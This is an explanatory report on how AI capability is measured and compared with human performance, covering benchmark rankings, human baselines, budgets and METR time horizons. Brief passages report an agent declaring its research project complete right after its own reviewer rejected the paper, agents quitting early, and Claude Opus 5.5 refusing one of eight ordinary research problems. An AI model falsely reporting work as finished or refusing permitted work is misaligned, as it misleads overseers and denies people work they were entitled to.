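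Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a new test that researchers wrote for ImageNet in 2019. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original, but their ranking hardly changed. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can rank models well even when its scores are poor measures of their ability. A developer choosing between two training methods needs only the ranking, whereas a regulator deciding whether a system is safe needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

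Hardt doesn't think today's rankings are as dependable. Some language models may have trained on more test-like material than others, which can put a worse model ahead. Fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before the test would correct for this. In a ranking that combines many tasks, adding weak models can also change the order of the best ones.

Even so, we can sometimes tell which of two gaps is larger. If A is better than B, B than C, and C than D, the gap from A to D must be larger than the gap from B to C on any scale that keeps the order. Lewis also accepts that people can compare some gaps when they are very unequal. The United States and North Korea clearly differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, although there is no unit of democracy. But such comparisons can't support a claim that progress has become 90% faster.

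### What thermometers needed

Thermometers once had the same problem. Mercury and alcohol expand unevenly as they warm, and in different ways, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer set to agree at two fixed points disagree in between. Nobody could check either one against the true temperature, because only thermometers could measure it.

The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), which Lewis recommends, describes how physicists resolved this circularity. In the 18th century, Jean-André De Luc mixed known amounts of hot and cold water and calculated the temperature each mixture should have. Mercury thermometers gave the closest readings, but the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which nobody had shown.

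In the 1840s Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed even when they held air of different densities. Thomson then defined the degree in a way that did not depend on any substance.

Researchers could easily adapt Regnault's test by dividing the benchmarks into two groups, building a separate capability index from each, and checking whether the gaps between models match after adjusting for differences in zero and unit. Ho and colleagues did part of this when they dropped random benchmarks and found similar rates of progress. Splitting the benchmarks by subject or age would be a stricter test, because random groups contain a similar mix of benchmarks.

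Passing would show that the scale is consistent, but not that ability is a quantity. The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that psychometricians, who measure mental traits, assume that traits such as intelligence are quantities when they choose their statistical models, and don't test the assumption.

Measurement theorists have worked out a test that doesn't depend on the choice of curve. Suppose model B scores the same on a hard benchmark as model A does on a medium one, and model C scores the same on the medium benchmark as B does on an easy one. If a score depends only on ability minus difficulty, then C must score the same on the hard benchmark as A does on the easy one. If those two scores repeatedly differed by more than chance would explain, ability and difficulty would not combine as the formula requires.

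The capability index would often fail this test because its formula gives each benchmark a different slope. A set of benchmarks with equal slopes might pass. According to Lewis, we would then have a real interval scale, but it would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly rather than capability. The second link, from answering questions to being capable, would be as loose as before.

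Michell also considers questions so precise that every model above a certain ability gets them right and every model below it gets them wrong. Results on such questions would rank the models perfectly but wouldn't show the distances between them. The logistic curve can estimate those distances only because models near a question's difficulty sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so its unit depends on how inconsistent they are. Michell thinks it would be strange if a real quantity disappeared as the test became more precise. Lewis replies that the more precise test may just be less informative, since a yes or no on each question provides much less information than a success rate.

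AI researchers may eventually find something like Thomson's theory. Lewis sees a hint of it in how regularly prediction error falls as developers use more computing power. But AI researchers are starting from a worse position than physicists did with temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly, whereas one measure of AI rises in a straight line and another exponentially. AI also has few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water.

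### The scales side by side

| Scale | Unit | True zero | Upper limit | How people are placed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | One question | Yes, as a count | 100%, often less in practice | Take the same test | Can't separate models near the ceiling |
| Human working time | Minute of a skilled newcomer's work | Yes | None in theory; about 16 hours on METR's tasks | Their times define the scale | Too few long tasks with measured times |
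| Capability index | Arbitrary point | No | None in theory | Added as extra test-takers | Steps depend on the tests and the assumed curve |
| Contest rating | Point (400 points = odds of 10 to 1) | No, though strength has one | Perfect play, in some games | Compete with the models | Shows who wins, not by how much |
| Prediction error on text | Bit | Yes, but out of reach | Randomness of the text | Guess the next word | Weak link to particular skills |
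| Forecasting score | Point relative to another forecaster | No; zero is a tie | Perfect foresight | Answer the same questions | Depends on how predictable the events are |
| Difficulty by program length | Bit | Yes | None | Attempt the same tasks | Depends on the programming language |
| Difficulty by share of people | Level (nominally a tenfold drop) | Disputed | About 11, with today's population | Their success rates define the levels | Real steps vary from scale to scale |
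| Moves in a game | Action | Yes | Fewest possible moves | Median successful player | Ignores reasoning and cost |
| Solved problems | Problem | Yes | Length of the list | Record of past solutions | Counts trivial and famous problems equally |
| Money | Dollar | Yes | What buyers will spend | Paid for the same work | Prices change when ability doesn't |

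## What a fair comparison of people and machines must fix

People and machines can be scored on the same scale without taking the same test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people and 20 AI models the same questions about pictures. Thirteen models scored higher than people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, which is too short a time to move their eyes. Only six scored higher than people who read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, but people's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 81.0%.

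Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as a standard because it is closest to how models take such tests. That condition still doesn't show the best people can do. Participants couldn't zoom in, and they got only 60.6% right on V*, a test about small details in large pictures, compared with a published human score of 98.95%.

Readers usually can't find out the conditions under which people took a test. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two had no human score, another 28 gave one without the number of people tested, and only one mentioned a time limit for people. Wei and colleagues examined AI evaluation more broadly in a paper at the 2025 ICML conference. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, they found that existing human baselines were not rigorous or well documented enough to support comparisons between people and AI, and drew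 up a checklist for better ones.

### Which people

The choice of test-takers can change a human baseline by tens of percentage points. The first three rows of the table come from the Policy Lab's collection of published scores. The last row comes from a study of 1,729 crowd workers that *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites.

| Test | Lower human score | Higher human score |
|---|---|---|
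| MMLU | 34.5% (crowd workers) | 89.8% (experts, as estimated by the test's makers) |
| Hardest MATH problems | 40% (one doctoral student in computer science) | 90% (a three-time Olympiad gold medallist) |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7% (experts recruited by OpenAI) | 81.2% (another group of experts) |
| ARC puzzles | 64% (average worker) | 99% (at least one of ten workers) |

Even the word "expert" isn't precise enough. A model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond does better than one group of experts and worse than another. The two groups' scores may differ because the test's makers kept only questions that experts had got right.

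*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of simple tasks that models get wrong, shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the human score. Four people tried each of 315 candidate tasks and answered correctly 80.3% of the time. The researchers dropped every task that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with some others. On the 136 tasks they kept, the same people's accuracy was 90.8%. Some of the rejected tasks were probably unclear or too hard, but others may have been dropped only because two people made careless mistakes. A new group could make similar mistakes on the tasks that were kept, so it would probably score a little below 90.8%.

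In the ARC study, the gap between 64% and 99% comes entirely from how the researchers counted. A model that solves 80% of the puzzles does better than the average worker but worse than ten workers combined. The usual human score for FrontierMath, 35%, is also a combined score, the share of problems solved by at least one team in a contest. About 40 mathematics students and specialists took part, with four and a half hours and internet access. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* adds that the participants came mostly from around Boston and included few specialists in analysis, a major branch of mathematics. Combining several attempts by several models would match such a group more closely than a single attempt by one model.

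The right group of people to compare a machine with depends on the purpose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That would suit a claim about people in general, but a hospital would want to compare a diagnostic model with its own doctors. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that claims of better-than-human performance often leave "human" undefined and depend on an unstated choice of a favourable group.

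### Why the winner can depend on the budget

RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour machine-learning tasks that METR later used for its time horizons, gave people and AI agents equal time. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. A test at only one of these lengths would have shown a clear winner and missed the reversal.

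METR (2026) explains this pattern with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which agents can find only some kinds of improvement. They find those quickly, and after that, spending more money improves the result very little. Running the agent a second time doesn't help much, because it finds the same improvements again. People are slower to start but keep finding new improvements.

METR measured the budget above which people outperform AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% cut in training time. Claude Opus 4.8 kept up with that rate until it had spent about $3,300. With $10,000, people would have cut training time by 4% at the same rate, while Opus 4.8 cut it by about 1.5%.

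This crossing point is only as reliable as the estimate for people, which relies mainly on interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses. The crossing point for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% cut costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. METR counted computing costs for the agents, where they made up 70% to 90% of most runs' cost, but not for people, because the contributors reported spending little on computing.

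A newer study found an AI model ahead of the best expert even on a long budget. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 experts and 20 models eight AI research problems. The experts and models only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for both. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for 40 hours and last up to 120 hours in total. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40.

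In Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison, both sides had the same amount of computing, but an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, about 32 times as much, mostly because of the expert's pay. Both sides also had the same number of hours, but a model can read and write far more than a person in 120 hours. Researchers can match the two sides on time, money or computing, but rarely on all three.

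If agents outperform people at every budget, researchers have no crossing point to report. METR (2026) points out that they can still compare what people and agents spend to reach the same score. This works even if the agent is far cheaper, as long as people can reach that score.

Which of two machines scores higher can also depend on the time limit. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), agents try to repair damaged neural networks. Gemini 4 Neon restored an average of 25% of the lost performance in 25 minutes. In two hours it restored 83%, overtaking GPT-6.2 Sol, which restored 65%. The experiment used only nine problems, but Neon's improvement was large.

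Agents may not use all the time or money they are given. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 often stopped after about an hour on an aircraft design task with a four-hour limit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours early, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. A comparison should therefore include the time and money each side used, as well as the limits it was given.

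### Tools and feedback

RE-Bench's human testers could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. TasteVal's experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. *Humanity's First Exam* allowed its testers only pen and paper or a plain notepad, because the models had no tools either.

What a comparison measures depends on whether the people tested may use AI. A test without AI help shows whether a model can beat an unaided person. But a company whose programmers already use AI needs to know whether a programmer with a model does better than the model alone, which a test of unaided people doesn't measure.

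A fair comparison must also fix how much feedback people and models get. On four of TasteVal's problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models, as often happens in real research. Claude Opus 5.0 dropped from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. They also didn't retest the experts without feedback, so we can't tell whether people would have lost as much.

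### Why METR's testers have a 90-minute horizon

Kwa and colleagues also applied their time-horizon formula to the people they had hired as testers, and found a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. This is puzzling, because METR paid the testers for up to eight hours per task, so their horizon should presumably have been about eight hours. OpenAI's o3 passed the testers' figure in April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, eight times that of the testers.

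The low figure comes from failed attempts. METR sets a task's length using only the times of people who succeed, but a horizon also depends on how many fail. Some testers lacked the expertise for the task they got. Others gave up on tasks they seemed able to do, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse by rewarding testers who moved on early to other tasks. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

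Suppose 100 people try a task that takes four hours when all goes well, and 30 succeed. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, a 30% success rate on four-hour tasks means a horizon of 1.5 hours. Now suppose 40 of the 70 who failed had the wrong background or left for better-paid work. Without them, 30 out of 60 succeed and the horizon is four hours, although nobody has become more skilled.

METR considers the 1.5-hour human horizon artificially low and warns against comparing it directly with models' horizons. But models also give up. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed attempts by o1 and found that it had abandoned the task too early in 16, which still counted against it. A fair comparison would either count quitting as failure for both people and models or push both to continue, as METR did with the agents in its NanoGPT study.

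*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the testers' failures to define another horizon, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the usual 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Accounting for human failure is reasonable, since nobody expects people to succeed every time, but with these data the measure gives models credit for beating people who had good reason to stop trying.

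### The same work by insiders

The finding that METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers is based on four issues. The table shows how long each group took, according to Kwa and colleagues. A score of 1 means the maintainers could accept the contractor's solution as it was, and 0.25 means they would have required changes first.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score |
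|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The times understate the gap on issue 8, where the contractor took more than five times as long and still didn't finish the job properly. Contractors often had to learn about tools that the maintainers used regularly. The models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project, so they differed from the contractors in more than speed.

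If METR timed all its tasks on people with this much inside knowledge, and the same ratios held, the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would fall to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because METR designs its usual tasks to need little background. METR also expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster than its testers even without inside knowledge.

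### One success or reliable success

TasteVal compares the best expert attempt on each problem with a model's average over six attempts. This favours the experts, but the advantage depends on how many of them took part, which was about three per problem. The best of three attempts picked at random from many similar experts will on average beat 75% of all such attempts, and the best of ten would beat 91%. Opus 5.5 therefore did better than a strong expert attempt, but TasteVal doesn't show that it would beat the best researcher in each field.

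Repeated attempts can help a machine in the same way. A model with a 20% chance of success has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the tries are independent. The extra tries are valuable when a computer can easily check each result, as in a search for a faster program, but not when the first attempt must be right, as in choosing a patient's first dose of a drug.

When failures have serious consequences, percentages can make a large gap look small. A person who succeeds 99.9% of the time and a model that succeeds 99% of the time differ by less than one percentage point, but the model fails ten times as often. METR suggests counting "nines" in such cases, so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Like a time horizon, this count has no upper limit, but measuring it takes very many attempts.

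### What a claim of superhuman performance must state

A claim that a machine exceeds people should state the task, the group of people, the budget, the success rate and the uncertainty. Without these, a claim such as "AI is now better than human researchers" is too vague to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why.

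The table sets out the TasteVal result in this form.

| What to state | Claude Opus 5.5 on TasteVal |
|---|---|
| Task | Design and interpret experiments on AI research problems with quick, clear scoring |
| People | 24 experts, at least two per problem, without AI help in designing experiments |
| Budget | 40 hours of computing and 120 hours in total per attempt; average cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert |
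| Success rate | Model's average over six attempts per problem, against the best expert attempt |
| Uncertainty | 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data when calculating the success rate. That makes sense in a study of ability, but an employer would count the refusal as a failure.

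The confidence interval reflects variation between problems and between attempts. With so few experts per problem, another group of experts might have set a noticeably higher or lower standard. The study estimated Claude Fable 5.1's efficiency at 1.68 times the experts', with an interval of 0.76 to 3.81. Since that interval includes 1, the study doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 is more efficient than the experts.
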